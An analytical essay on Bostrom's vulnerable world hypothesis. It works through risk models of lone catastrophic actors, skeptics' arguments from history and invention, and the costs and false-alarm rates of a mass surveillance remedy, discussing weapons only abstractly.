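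John Sotos used the same reasoning to estimate how long civilizations last, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). In his model, *E* is the number of people able to end their civilization, and *P* is each such person's chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that the civilization survives for *t* years is (1 − *P*) raised to the power *E* × *t*, which gives an average lifespan of slightly less than 1/(*E* × *P*). If 100,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, the average lifespan is ten years, and half of such civilizations end within about seven.

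Sotos used data from PubMed, a database of biomedical research papers, in estimating *E*. Even with optimistic values of *P*, his median survival time for human civilization was decades to centuries. A median of one century means that *E* × *P* is about 0.7% a year. With 100,000 empowered people, *P* would be only about one in 14 million a year for each person. The model can therefore give an alarming result even when people are far more restrained than in the one-in-a-million example.

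The model is only as reliable as its two inputs. Research papers can show how many people work in a field, but not how many of them could end a civilization, and nobody has observed *P*.

Sotos also considered the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations in such a large universe. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) had already proposed that every species advanced enough for spaceflight soon destroys itself, when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Sotos calculated that only one civilization in 10²⁴ would be left after 80 times the median survival time, since the number of survivors halves with each median period and 2⁸⁰ is about 10²⁴. With a median of a century, that would take 8,000 years, during which a civilization could not develop a defense, change its policing or reduce the number of people with access. In Bostrom's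 terms, it would have to stay in the semi-anarchic default condition the entire time. The lack of any sign of aliens has many other possible explanations, so it gives this model little support.

### A growing number of empowered actors

Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, object that Sotos holds *E* constant. They call this "unfounded" because technological civilizations tend to change quickly, and those that stop developing new technology will deplete their resources. They replace Sotos's fixed *E* with one that grows exponentially, since more people can afford the equipment as it gets cheaper.

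Shovelain and Turchin first work out a case in which the number of agents stays fixed. With 100 groups, each with a one-in-100,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the accumulated risk reaches 10% after about a century and 95% after about 3,000 years. When they let the number of agents grow, the accumulated risk rises from 1.4% to 98.7% in ten years. They conclude that nearly all the danger would fall in a "dangerous decade", which could begin as early as the 2020s.

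The ten-year figure is too short on their own assumptions. Their paper circulates as an unfinished draft, with queries about the equations still in the text. They say the number of agents doubles every two years, but in their formula it grows by a factor of 2.7 in that time. They also apply each year's number of agents to all the earlier years, when there were fewer. With a true doubling and a year-by-year sum, the same rise from 1.4% to 98.7% takes between 16 and 17 years. That is still a very short time for a civilization's ruin to go from unlikely to almost certain, so the correction doesn't change their main point.

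If the number of empowered actors in the earlier example starts at 100,000 and doubles every two years, while each actor's annual chance stays at one in a million, the annual risk rises from about 10% at the start to about 33% after four years and 96% after ten. The accumulated risk over the decade is over 99.9%, compared with 63% if the number of actors stays constant.

Growth in the number of empowered actors also makes the result less sensitive to *p*, whose value nobody knows. Shovelain and Turchin found that making each agent ten times less dangerous delays the catastrophe by only about five years. With a true doubling every two years, the delay is just under seven. If the number of actors is growing this fast, lowering *p* from one person in a million to one in ten million changes the date by only a few years.

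The weak part of the argument is the assumed growth rate in the number of people able to end civilization. Shovelain and Turchin take this rate from computing hardware and the falling price of reading DNA, but a cheaper tool does not give every buyer the ability to end civilization. The number of people with that ability might grow slowly, or jump once and then level off. They also recognize that smaller catastrophes might stop technological progress before larger ones became possible, which would make the risk self-limiting. They think this limit would fail if the number of dangerous agents grew so quickly that many smaller catastrophes happened together and added up to a global one.

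### Why halving the residual might barely help

Bostrom thinks that reducing the number of dangerous people would achieve little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%.

Bostrom reasons that nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be, or whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilization. He proposes a prior, a probability distribution adopted before looking at specific evidence, that is roughly uniform in the logarithm of the number of attackers needed. Under such a log-uniform prior, the number is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000.

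Suppose the residual has 8,000 people, all of whom would attack. Civilization falls if the number of attackers needed is 8,000 or less. The range from 1 to 8,000 spans 3.9 powers of ten, and the range from 1 to 4,000 spans 3.6. Halving the residual therefore removes only 0.3 of the 3.9 powers of ten, which reduces the risk by about 7.7%. In general, halving a residual of *A* people reduces the risk by log 2 / log *A*. The top of the prior's range does not affect this ratio, provided it is at least *A*.

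This formula, which Bostrom does not give, fits his estimate well. A 10% reduction corresponds to a residual of about 1,000 people, and a 5% reduction to a residual of about a million. A log-uniform prior therefore implies roughly his range if between one person in 8 million and one in 8,000 belongs to the residual.

The result depends heavily on the low end of the prior. A log-uniform distribution that starts at 1 gives a lot of weight to technologies with which a handful of people could end civilization, and against those it hardly helps to go from 8,000 people to 4,000. If such technologies are impossible, halving does more:

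| Fewest attackers that could ever suffice | Fall in risk when 8,000 becomes 4,000 |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 33% |

To illustrate the prior, Bostrom considers a technology that lets an average individual kill at least a million people. He suggests that it may be roughly as likely to let that person kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone. The numbers of attackers needed to kill 1.2 billion people are then 1,200, 120, 12, 2 and 1. Civilization falls in all five cases whether there are 8,000 attackers or 4,000, so that halving makes no difference. Going from 2,000 to 1,000 saves civilization in one of the five cases, which reduces the risk of collapse by 20%. Averaged over many halvings, the gain is about six percentage points per halving, close to Bostrom's estimate, though any particular halving could be useless or quite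 valuable.

Giving the five levels equal odds is also a generous assumption about destructive power. Shovelain and Turchin cite Willard Wells's suggestion that smaller catastrophes are two or three times as probable as larger ones. If each of Bostrom's levels were half as likely as the one below it, going from 2,000 attackers to 1,000 would reduce the risk by about 52%, instead of the 20% under equal odds. A log-uniform prior is a reasonable way to express ignorance about scale, but it can't establish whether the real number is 5% or 50%.

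The calculation also leaves out time. It assumes that everyone in the residual will attack, so only their number matters. If one attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, and 100,000 empowered actors each have a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year, the expected number of attacks is only 0.1 a year. Making everyone half as likely to act would reduce the annual risk from 9.5% to 4.9% and the ten-year risk from 63% to 39%. The average wait for a catastrophe would double from 10 years to 20. Bostrom says elsewhere in the paper that it can help to "buy a little time" for other measures. The gain would be much smaller if the number of empowered actors doubled every two years, since the risk would then be back at its old level after two years.

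His pessimism about changing people's motives is therefore most justified when far more people are willing to attack than are needed. He accepts that it is least justified in the early years of a dangerous technology, while few people can use it and employers can screen them. Ćirković adds in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the residual's membership can change, so its size can too.

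### Destroying a city and destroying civilization

Bostrom defines the apocalyptic residual as people who would act in ways that destroy civilization, but when he argues that this group is large enough to be dangerous, he counts people who would destroy one city. Some of them, such as extortionists, need civilization to continue, because ransom money is worthless in a ruined economy.

Read broadly, the definition covers anyone whose act contributes to the end of civilization, whatever outcome they wanted. Bostrom's list of motives fits this reading. Torres prefers a much narrower test, described in *who shapes global risk*, under which an apocalyptic agent is someone who would press a button that instantly killed every human being. Torres argues that most terrorists would fail this test because their goals depend on people surviving. For example, the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed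 Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity.

The broad reading fits easy nukes, since the bombers' reasons don't affect the total damage. A weapon that could end civilization in a single use requires the narrow reading, or something close to it, because an avenger who hates one country or an extortionist who threatens one mayor has no use for a disease that would kill billions of people everywhere. The share of people who would knowingly end civilization must be smaller than the share who would destroy a city, so Bostrom's figure of one in a million for people who would destroy a city cannot simply serve as *p* for those who would end civilization.

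This affects the halving estimate too, because the calculation uses the same residual for every level of destruction. It would be more realistic to assume that fewer people would be willing to use a deadlier weapon. Suppose 8,000 people would each kill a million, and the number of willing people dropped tenfold with every tenfold rise in deaths. Then 800 people would be willing to kill ten million each, 80 to kill a hundred million and 8 to kill a billion. At each level there would still be more than enough people to reach 1.2 billion deaths. If the number dropped a hundredfold each time, only 80 people would be willing to kill ten million each, when 120 were needed, and fewer than one would be willing to kill a hundred million. So the argument works if the number of willing people falls no faster than the deaths per person rise, but it can fail if the number falls faster, and nobody knows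 how fast it would fall.

Someone might devastate the world without wanting to, for example by releasing a disease they believed would stay within one region. That person would fail Torres's test but should still be included in the calculation.

### One in a million of what?

Bostrom calls it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. He cites no survey or crime statistic for this, and the share would be very hard to measure. If nobody in a group commits an act during *n* person-years of opportunity, the true annual rate is probably below 3/*n*, by a statistical rule of thumb. Ruling out a rate of one in a million a year would therefore take about three million person-years in which people had the power to destroy a city and nobody used it.

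No group has come close to that. Bostrom, drawing on Daniel Ellsberg, notes that more American officers were physically able to launch nuclear weapons during the Cold War than were authorized to. If there were 1,000 such officers for 40 years, the absence of any unauthorized launch would only show that the annual rate among them was probably below about one in 13,000. They were also under military discipline and were not a random sample of humanity. Evidence about real attackers can narrow the range somewhat, but it comes from people who had much weaker weapons.

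Even if the figure of one in a million were correct, it is a share of people, not a yearly rate of attacks. The 8,000 people in the residual might all attack in the first month, or each might attack at some point in a long life. Attacks spread evenly over 50 years would average 160 a year.

Whether the one-in-a-million chance that a person attacks covers one year or 50 matters less for easy nukes than one might expect. Even spread over 50 years, there would be 160 attacks a year, and attackers who each chose a different target would hit the 300 largest metropolitan economies in less than two years. The distinction matters much more for a single-use weapon. If 100,000 people can use the weapon and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so at some point in 50 years, the risk is about 0.2% a year and 2% over ten years. Treating Bostrom's one in a million as an annual probability gives 9.5%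 a year and 63% over ten years, which overstates the risk by a factor of around 30 to 50.

The calculations also assume that people decide independently, but Bostrom expects one attack to give other people the idea. Wars, ideologies and economic collapses can also influence many people in the same way at once.

When one use is enough, such shared influences reduce the risk for a given average chance of attack per person. Suppose a society is equally likely to turn out with an annual chance per person of two in a million or of zero. The average is still one in a million, but with 100,000 empowered actors the risk over ten years is 43% instead of 63%, because in half of the possible societies nobody attacks.

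When devastation would take hundreds of attacks, clustering can raise the risk rather than lower it. An average of 30 attacks a year might mean 30 every year, which governments could perhaps learn to contain. It might also mean none for nine years and 300 in the tenth, which could empty the world's cities before anyone had time to respond.

### What the definition already assumes

A Type-1 vulnerability would probably devastate a world that stayed in the default condition, because Bostrom defines it by that outcome. The definition does not establish whether any technology fits it.

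The default condition includes an apocalyptic residual by definition, so a world without such people would not be in that condition, and their absence could not refute the vulnerable world hypothesis. Whether our own world contains such people, and how many, is still an empirical question.

A category can reasonably be defined by its effects, as a lethal dose is, but showing that something belongs in it requires evidence about the particular case. To show that a real technology is a Type-1 vulnerability, we would have to estimate how many people could use it, how many of them would, how soon, and how much each would destroy. If cheap atomic bombs spread across the world and a century passed without devastation, the definition would still stand, but Bostrom would have been wrong to classify easy nukes as a Type-1 vulnerability.

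## The case that no such technology is likely

Easy nukes are imaginary, and several writers doubt that anything like them will ever exist. Some argue from history, because no lone attacker has been able to kill very many people. Another objection is based on how inventions come about.

### A trend that Hanson could not find

When Bostrom released his working paper, people often said that small groups were becoming more dangerous. The World Economic Forum article *As technology advances, how do we make sure it isn't being weaponized?* (2016) warned of an "undesired democratisation of the capacity to inflict major damage". The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017), thought that the damage a single attacker could do was growing exponentially. He accepted that violence had declined over the centuries, but that decline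 describes the average person with average technology, and he worried about the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. He expected that a hobbyist would eventually be able to set off a nuclear weapon.

Schneier gave no measurements. In his 2018 Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson listed the things people said were getting more dangerous in the hands of small groups: guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes. He had "yet to see anyone show a data series" with such a trend for any of them. Hanson aimed this criticism more at people in the technology world than at Bostrom's paper, which he acknowledged does not claim that our world is vulnerable.

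Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, proposed in *Myth of the Lone Villain* that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He published the post on his blog, The Technium, in 2012 and later updated it. Weapons experts he asked estimated that one person could kill several hundred enemies. Old methods such as setting a fire or sinking a boat gave about the same figure as machine guns and drones. He also found no one on Wikipedia's long list of rampage killers who had killed more than 100 people.

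If Kelly's ceiling holds, the apocalyptic residual is far too weak to devastate civilization. If the residual were one in a million, or 8,000 people, and each of them killed 500, they would kill 4 million people, or 0.05% of humanity. Each attacker would have to kill 300 times as many to reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths.

In a 2018 tweet that Hanson quotes, Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, described plotting weapons on the Theoretical Lethality Index. This index, from the military historian Trevor Dupuy, measures how many casualties a weapon could cause in an hour under ideal conditions. It rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But Sandberg found that nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and he noted that heavier weapons need big support teams. He also reported finding no strong trend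 in the damage that small actors can do.

The result of such a comparison depends heavily on the bomb and price chosen. By Brookings' figures, each of the first American bombs cost about a thousand times as much as a modern B83, so that choice alone could change the answer by a factor of a thousand or more. Equal lethality per dollar also does not mean that one person is equally dangerous with either weapon, because firing a million dollars' worth of rifles takes many people.

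Kelly makes a similar comparison using deaths per person involved, but he is inconsistent about whom he counts. For the attacks of September 11, 2001, he divides about 3,000 deaths by the 19 hijackers, leaving out everyone who designed and built the airliners, and gets roughly 150 deaths per hijacker. For the atomic bombings of Japan, he divides 100,000 to 400,000 deaths by the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project and gets something near one death per worker. If he had counted only the attackers in both cases, the dozen or so men who flew the Hiroshima mission would have killed thousands each.

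The better count depends on whether the builders have already done their work. Someone who steals a finished weapon benefits from the labor of everyone who made it but doesn't need their consent. The same is true of someone who buys ordinary products that turn out to work as a weapon, like the glass, metal and battery in the easy-nukes story.

The flat record that Kelly describes is stronger evidence against Schneier than against Bostrom. If one person's killing power had doubled every 20 years, it would have grown about a thousandfold in the two centuries before Kelly wrote, and a lone attacker could have killed hundreds of thousands of people. Any exponential trend must have been much slower than that. Bostrom's argument does not depend on a trend, because the discovery of easy nukes would be a sudden jump, and a graph of deaths per attacker would look flat until it happened. Hanson and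 Sandberg wrote in 2018, before anyone could measure what current AI models enable one person to do.

### The need for accomplices

Kelly's explanation for the flat record would also apply to future weapons. He argues that more powerful technologies take more people to develop and operate, and that the more people a project needs, the more resistance there will be to using it for killing. A lone inventor would have trouble keeping the equipment running. He would also have to keep the weapon safe until he wanted to use it, and test it without killing himself or his family. Kelly accepts that people could invent something that would let one person kill thousands, but he expects social pressure to prevent them from getting the money and engineers they would need.

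The need for cooperation is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build a doomsday machine alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that many people cooperating for harmless reasons could discover something dangerous. In the easy-nukes story, physicists spend years publishing ordinary research without having to agree to make a weapon, and the work that needed cooperation is finished by the time somebody sees the danger.

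Kelly replies that society tries to make each new technology safer as it spreads, for example by keeping explosive things far from homes. That works for dangers people notice in time. In his updated post, he also considers whether cheap superhuman AI could replace the hundreds of helpers a villain would otherwise need. He grants that this may be possible, but expects society to use the same AI to find and stop the villains.

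The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), shares Kelly's view that powerful weapons require many people, and he breaks the danger down into a series of fractions, starting with the proportion of people who want to commit mass murder. Only some of them could make an effective weapon, and only some of those would succeed in using it. Of the successful attacks, only a few would end civilization instead of causing "a nuisance, a blow, or even a disaster".

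Suppose that 8,000 people want to cause mass destruction, 1% of them are competent, 10% of the competent ones succeed, and 1% of the successful attacks end civilization. The expected number of civilization-ending attacks is 0.08. Bostrom could accept this multiplication, since his own argument has the same form. But if an invention made all 8,000 people competent and changed nothing else, the expected number would rise to 8. Pinker's fractions are small for current weapons, and his argument is reassuring only if no invention will make several of them large at once.

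### Reasoning from extreme cases

Hanson also distrusts scenarios like easy nukes as a guide to policy. He cites the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law", meaning a rule designed for an extreme case may work badly in ordinary ones. He thinks it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against equally unlikely ones that call for less. He adds that governments seem to handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and suggests studying their response to the wilder predictions about nanotechnology as an example.

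Pinker argues in an essay adapted from his book that false alarms can do great harm. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" set off the 1960s nuclear arms race, and the possibility that Iraq was developing nuclear weapons served to justify the 2003 invasion. Before 2000, computer scientists warned that programs storing only the last two digits of the year would crash. The world spent $100 billion on reprogramming, but many countries and small businesses that had not prepared had no problems either.

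Pinker also doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of such disasters. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so he regards a figure of 1% or 0.001% as little more than an expression of the estimator's confidence. He expects these figures to be too high, because people tend to judge an event more probable if they can easily imagine it.

Pinker's doubts about estimating rare events are a fair objection to anyone who gives a precise probability for the vulnerable world hypothesis, but they apply equally to people who are sure the probability is tiny. They therefore support Bostrom's modest claim that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. Hanson's warning is about what governments should do, and governments might respond foolishly even to a real danger.

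### The Friendly World Hypothesis

Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis gives skeptics a positive claim to defend. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life and thinks it made sense when even medium-scale destruction was very difficult, but he has come to doubt it. He has found that some people refuse to discuss whether cheap and simple recipes for catastrophe are possible. He says they are in practice choosing the friendly view without arguing for it.

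Nielsen prefers to define the friendly world hypothesis as a position that is interesting in its own right, with a continuum of views between it and Bostrom's. Someone who puts the chance of a black ball at 30%, for example, rejects the friendly hypothesis without accepting the vulnerable one. The simplest alternative would be to define a friendly world as the negation of Bostrom's hypothesis. Exactly one of the two would then have to be true, but Nielsen considers that a minor benefit. He writes that "several things go wrong" with this approach, but does not list them.

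Simply negating Bostrom's hypothesis is a poor way to define a friendly world, for at least two reasons. The hypothesis has the form "if technological development continues, then...", and in elementary logic, denying an "if-then" statement means asserting the first part and denying the second. The negation would therefore imply that technological development will continue, which someone who believes in a friendly world need not predict. The negation would also be true if the worst invention ever made gave civilization a 50% chance of devastation, because 50% is not "extremely likely", yet hardly anyone would call that world friendly.

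Nielsen's wording has the second problem too, since a 50% chance of ruin does not make ruin nearly inevitable. Nielsen also writes about a greater harm, the end of civilization, whereas Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15% of humanity. An invention that was almost certain to kill a fifth of the world's people, but could do nothing worse, would make the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense while leaving it friendly in Nielsen's. To contradict Bostrom, a skeptic has to deny that inventions will cause even the amount of harm set by Bostrom's lower threshold.

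### Why it has not happened already

One argument for a friendly world is that if a catastrophe were easy to cause, it would have happened already. As Nielsen notes, people have used this argument to rule out ice-nine, a form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. If ice-nine were easy to form, it would have formed by chance in Earth's history, and we would not exist. The argument also works fairly well against the literal easy nuke. An incandescent light bulb sends an electric current through a metal filament inside glass, and people have switched on billions of them without causing a nuclear explosion.

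Nielsen replies that even billions of years of random motion have produced only an infinitesimal fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, because the number of ways to arrange a group of molecules grows exponentially with the size of the group. A person who understood water deeply would use that understanding to look for the dangerous arrangements. Nielsen argues that new weapons usually come from directed searches like this, so the fact that none has arisen by chance in nature is weak evidence that people will never make one. He doesn't claim that ice-nine or easy nukes are likely.

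A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a dangerous recipe has 20 steps with 30 options at each, which makes about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible recipes. If natural processes had produced a billion of them at random every second since the Earth formed, they would have covered at most about one in 2,500. A chemist who could tell after each step whether it was right would need no more than 600 trials. But if the recipe showed no sign of working until the last step, and no theory pointed toward it, the chemist would also have to search at random, and much more slowly than nature.

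Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand to show that a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it. A thin layer of magnesium oxide, left over from a time when the air contained a little oxygen, protects the grains. Carbon dioxide suppresses ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Then somebody produces a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium ignites and burns so hot that it breaks down the surrounding carbon dioxide, which supplies more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the sands. Any of the inhabitants could start this fire once they understood the chemistry, though until then they would have found the idea absurd.

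Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, and he does not discuss natural causes of fire. If lightning or a meteorite could ignite the sand, it would have burned long before anyone could study it, so the example needs a planet where only deliberate chemistry can ignite it. Even then, the first fire might be a laboratory accident, which would be closer to Bostrom's Type 0 than to Type 1. If the details are correct, the example shows that known physics allows a vulnerable world whose inhabitants don't suspect the danger. It is little evidence that Earth is such a world, since lightning has been igniting forests here for hundreds of millions of years.

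The planet does illustrate another of Nielsen's points, that a recipe's danger depends on its surroundings as well as on the laws of physics. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. Something that was always safe can therefore become dangerous when the world around it changes. A malicious computer program could not have hurt anyone in 1900, because there were no computers to run it.

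### How much a safe record proves

Pinker relies instead on the record of failed warnings. In *The Future of Progress*, a chapter of *Enlightenment Now*, he observes that nuclear terrorism has never happened, "in defiance of forty years of expert predictions". He also quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who asked in 1830 why people who see nothing but improvement behind them should expect nothing but deterioration ahead.

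The failed predictions are a good reason to be skeptical of experts who say that terrorists will soon get guarded plutonium, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a weapon that needs no guarded material. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, an interviewee similarly says that there have been no pandemic-scale biological attacks because the capability does not exist yet, but that at some point it will. That may be right, but people could give the same answer after any number of years without an attack. Even Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready*, which predicts that technology will empower people to commit large-scale violence, allows that it may do so less than anticipated.

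How much a safe record should reassure someone depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose people have made 1,000 major inventions, each a random draw from the urn, and none was a black ball. Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every possible share of black balls is equally likely at the start. After *n* safe draws, the probability that the next *m* will all be safe is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is only about 50% for the next 1,000 inventions. But someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the urn held no black balls, and otherwise agreed with Laplace, should be about 99.9% sure that it holds none after the same 1,000 safe draws.

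Survivorship bias also weakens the historical record as evidence, because if a black ball had killed everyone, nobody would be left to examine the record. This matters less for Bostrom's threshold, because a disaster that killed 15% of humanity would leave 85% to remember it. The lack of any such disaster from humanity's own inventions is therefore evidence that devastating inventions have been rare so far. It is weaker evidence about inventions far more powerful than anything people have tried.

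Bostrom's hypothesis sets no date, so no period of safety, however long, could refute it. Nielsen agrees that it is not testable in the usual sense. He notes that even inventing a cheap technology that wiped us out would not prove it, because that would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable.

Given unlimited time, even a small risk can make an open-ended prediction come true. If there is a 1% chance of drawing a black ball in each century, the total chance passes 50% after about 6,900 years and keeps rising toward certainty. A skeptic can accept that every century carries some risk and still reject the prediction if the risk falls fast enough. If it starts at 1% and halves each century, the total over all future time stays below 2%. The risk might fall like this if the most important discoveries came early and later ones mostly refined them.

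Nielsen thinks people will never discover most possible technologies, because there are so many possible arrangements of matter and information. This helps the skeptics, because it means a black ball could stay in the urn forever. In that case, Bostrom's loose statement, that the urn contains at least one black ball, would be true, but his exact statement, that humanity will at some point gain the dangerous capabilities, could still be false.

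### Looking into the urn

Ćirković objects to treating inventions as random draws. He thinks an urn may suit a philosophical thought experiment but is at best a very crude model of the real world. A new branch of technology requires long development, testing and optimization, and engineers can usually explain each step in terms of technologies they already have. He therefore proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows which inventions lead to which. People could then identify the black-ball technologies and avoid developing them.

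Ćirković compares this to repairing a car. An owner who knows nothing about cars could never guess which of tens of thousands of parts has failed, but a good mechanic knows roughly what the parts do and which ones tend to wear out. For technologies that do not exist yet, he points to exploratory engineering, which studies what known physics allows and what people could plausibly build in the future. He also describes methods from the aerospace industry that compare technological options by combining techniques such as expert surveys, patent analysis and computer simulation.

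If such a map is possible, people could foresee a black ball, which would make the world less vulnerable. Bostrom partly accepts this with his textured balls, and he adds that the urn must be "highly tubular", since some technologies have to come before others. For example, a society is unlikely to use both jet planes and flint axes.

Ćirković concedes that the space of possible technologies may be too complex to map. The fact that nobody has yet predicted a technology suggests that it is only weakly connected to existing knowledge. The worst threats might also work through culture instead of explosions, for example through far more advanced versions of today's deepfakes, and predicting those could long take more resources than we can spare. But he points out that people have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte argued that we would never know the chemical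 composition of distant stars, and Orville Wright said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says the space cannot be mapped.

His examples are at least as good an argument against the map as for it. Wright helped invent the airplane but failed to foresee what it would soon be able to do. Experts have also struggled to foresee misuse. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Emerging Technology Intersections and Partnerships for Counterproliferation* (2020), Margaret Kosal of the Georgia Institute of Technology said that a lack of creativity and a narrow focus on complex technologies with large impact had limited scientists and policymakers, while trivial methods continued to surprise them. Easy nukes would have a large impact but would not be complex, so forecasters with these habits could easily miss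 them.

An accurate map of which dangerous technologies are possible could also help people who would misuse it. Nielsen reports that a physicist named Peter Zimmerman read the interview in which Ted Taylor mentioned a very simple crude bomb, and then worked out a design. Nielsen suspects that for some dangerous technologies, knowing they are possible is almost enough to bring them into existence.

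## The case against the surveillance remedy

If nobody can reliably foresee a black ball, governments will have to deal with one after somebody has drawn it. Secrecy, bans on materials and the threat of punishment would all fail against easy nukes, so Bostrom concludes that states would need to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction.

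For the worst weapons, surveillance by most states would not be enough. If one release of a disease could kill billions, a single state that refused to monitor its people would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refuses out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy and otherwise governs admirably. So he adds strong global governance to the remedy, which could compel reluctant states to take part.

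Bostrom's argument for surveillance assumes that no good defense exists. In the online discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of his remedy, one participant points out that very good vaccines or protective equipment would also be enough against a biological black ball. Bostrom can accept this, since his argument covers weapons for which protection is impossible or comes too late.

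### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive policing with a system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send police or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways people could use such a system.

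Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to around $140 per person per year. When he published in 2019, monitoring the 7.7 billion people then alive would have cost about 1.2% of world GDP, which was about $88 trillion at market exchange rates. For eight billion people the cost is $1.12 trillion, and world GDP has since passed $112 trillion, so the claim is now roughly right. Bostrom thinks that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes.

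The cost would be a larger share of the economy in poor countries than the global average. In a country that produces $1,000 per person, $140 per person is 14% of the economy. Unless richer countries paid, the surveillance system would have gaps in the poorest countries.

The price also leaves little room for human judgment. Spending one minute a day on each person would require about 17 million officers working eight-hour shifts every day. At $10 an hour, their pay would use up more than 40% of the $140. The software would therefore have to filter out almost everything it recorded without human review.

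### A hundred innocent people for every plotter

Even very accurate software makes many mistakes when it screens eight billion people. Suppose that one person in a million, or 8,000 people, belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and that a test identifies all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about eight million innocent people, so anyone it flagged would have only about a 0.1% chance of belonging to the residual.

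| Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per real member |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 10 |

Bostrom expects that after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, so a test for plotters could wrongly flag no more than 0.01% of people. He also imagines states jailing anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. The two figures roughly match, because a group whose members each have exactly a 1% chance contains 99 innocent people for every attacker.

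A real test would also miss people. If it found only half of the residual, 4,000 dangerous people would stay free, and the number of innocent people flagged for each one caught would double. Belonging to the residual also doesn't mean having a plot under way. If the 8,000 attacked evenly over 50 years, or 160 a year, a test for this year's attackers that wrongly flagged 0.1% of people would flag 50,000 innocent people for each attacker. To reduce that number to 100, the test could wrongly flag only one person in 500,000.

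These numbers are a much stronger objection to preemptive prison than to the Panopticon. Bostrom presents mass incarceration as something states might attempt if they lacked universal monitoring, and suggests they could instead tag a long list of suspects. A false alarm from a tag would usually lead to a short, unpleasant conversation for the wearer.

A second check could also remove some false alarms. In one version, the system sends an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. If each citizen independently misjudged 5% of innocent clips, about 3% of those clips would reach the authorities. If each misjudged 10%, more than half would. The innocent clips they reviewed would be ones the software had already wrongly flagged, so they might be unusually hard to judge.

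The police could reduce false alarms by ignoring weak signs, but they would then miss more attackers. How many misses civilization could survive depends on the weapon. If 8,000 people tried to use easy nukes and the police stopped 99% of them, 80 attacks would succeed, which civilization might survive. If 8,000 people tried to release a disease that could end civilization by itself, the police would have a 90% chance of stopping them all only if each attacker had no more than about a 1 in 76,000 chance of getting through. If just eight people tried, the limit would be about 1 in 76.

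Bostrom says that whether policing is feasible also depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from harmless behavior. All three factors make the easy nuke hard to police. For example, someone running a current through metal between two sheets of glass might be repairing a lamp. Five people spending a year preparing a disease as a weapon would give the police many more chances to notice.

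### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom thinks it might be too late to start building such a system after a dangerous discovery appears. The system would take many years to build, but governments could have only hours or days to respond if a popular blogger turned last week's laboratory result into a recipe for mass destruction. He also doubts that states would cooperate quickly once they saw a danger. During the Cold War, decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, even though people widely accepted that nuclear war was a real threat.

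He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to use the full capacity. He quotes Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory home cameras that officials switched on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to get rid of, and a malicious or panicked government could eventually use them to watch everyone.

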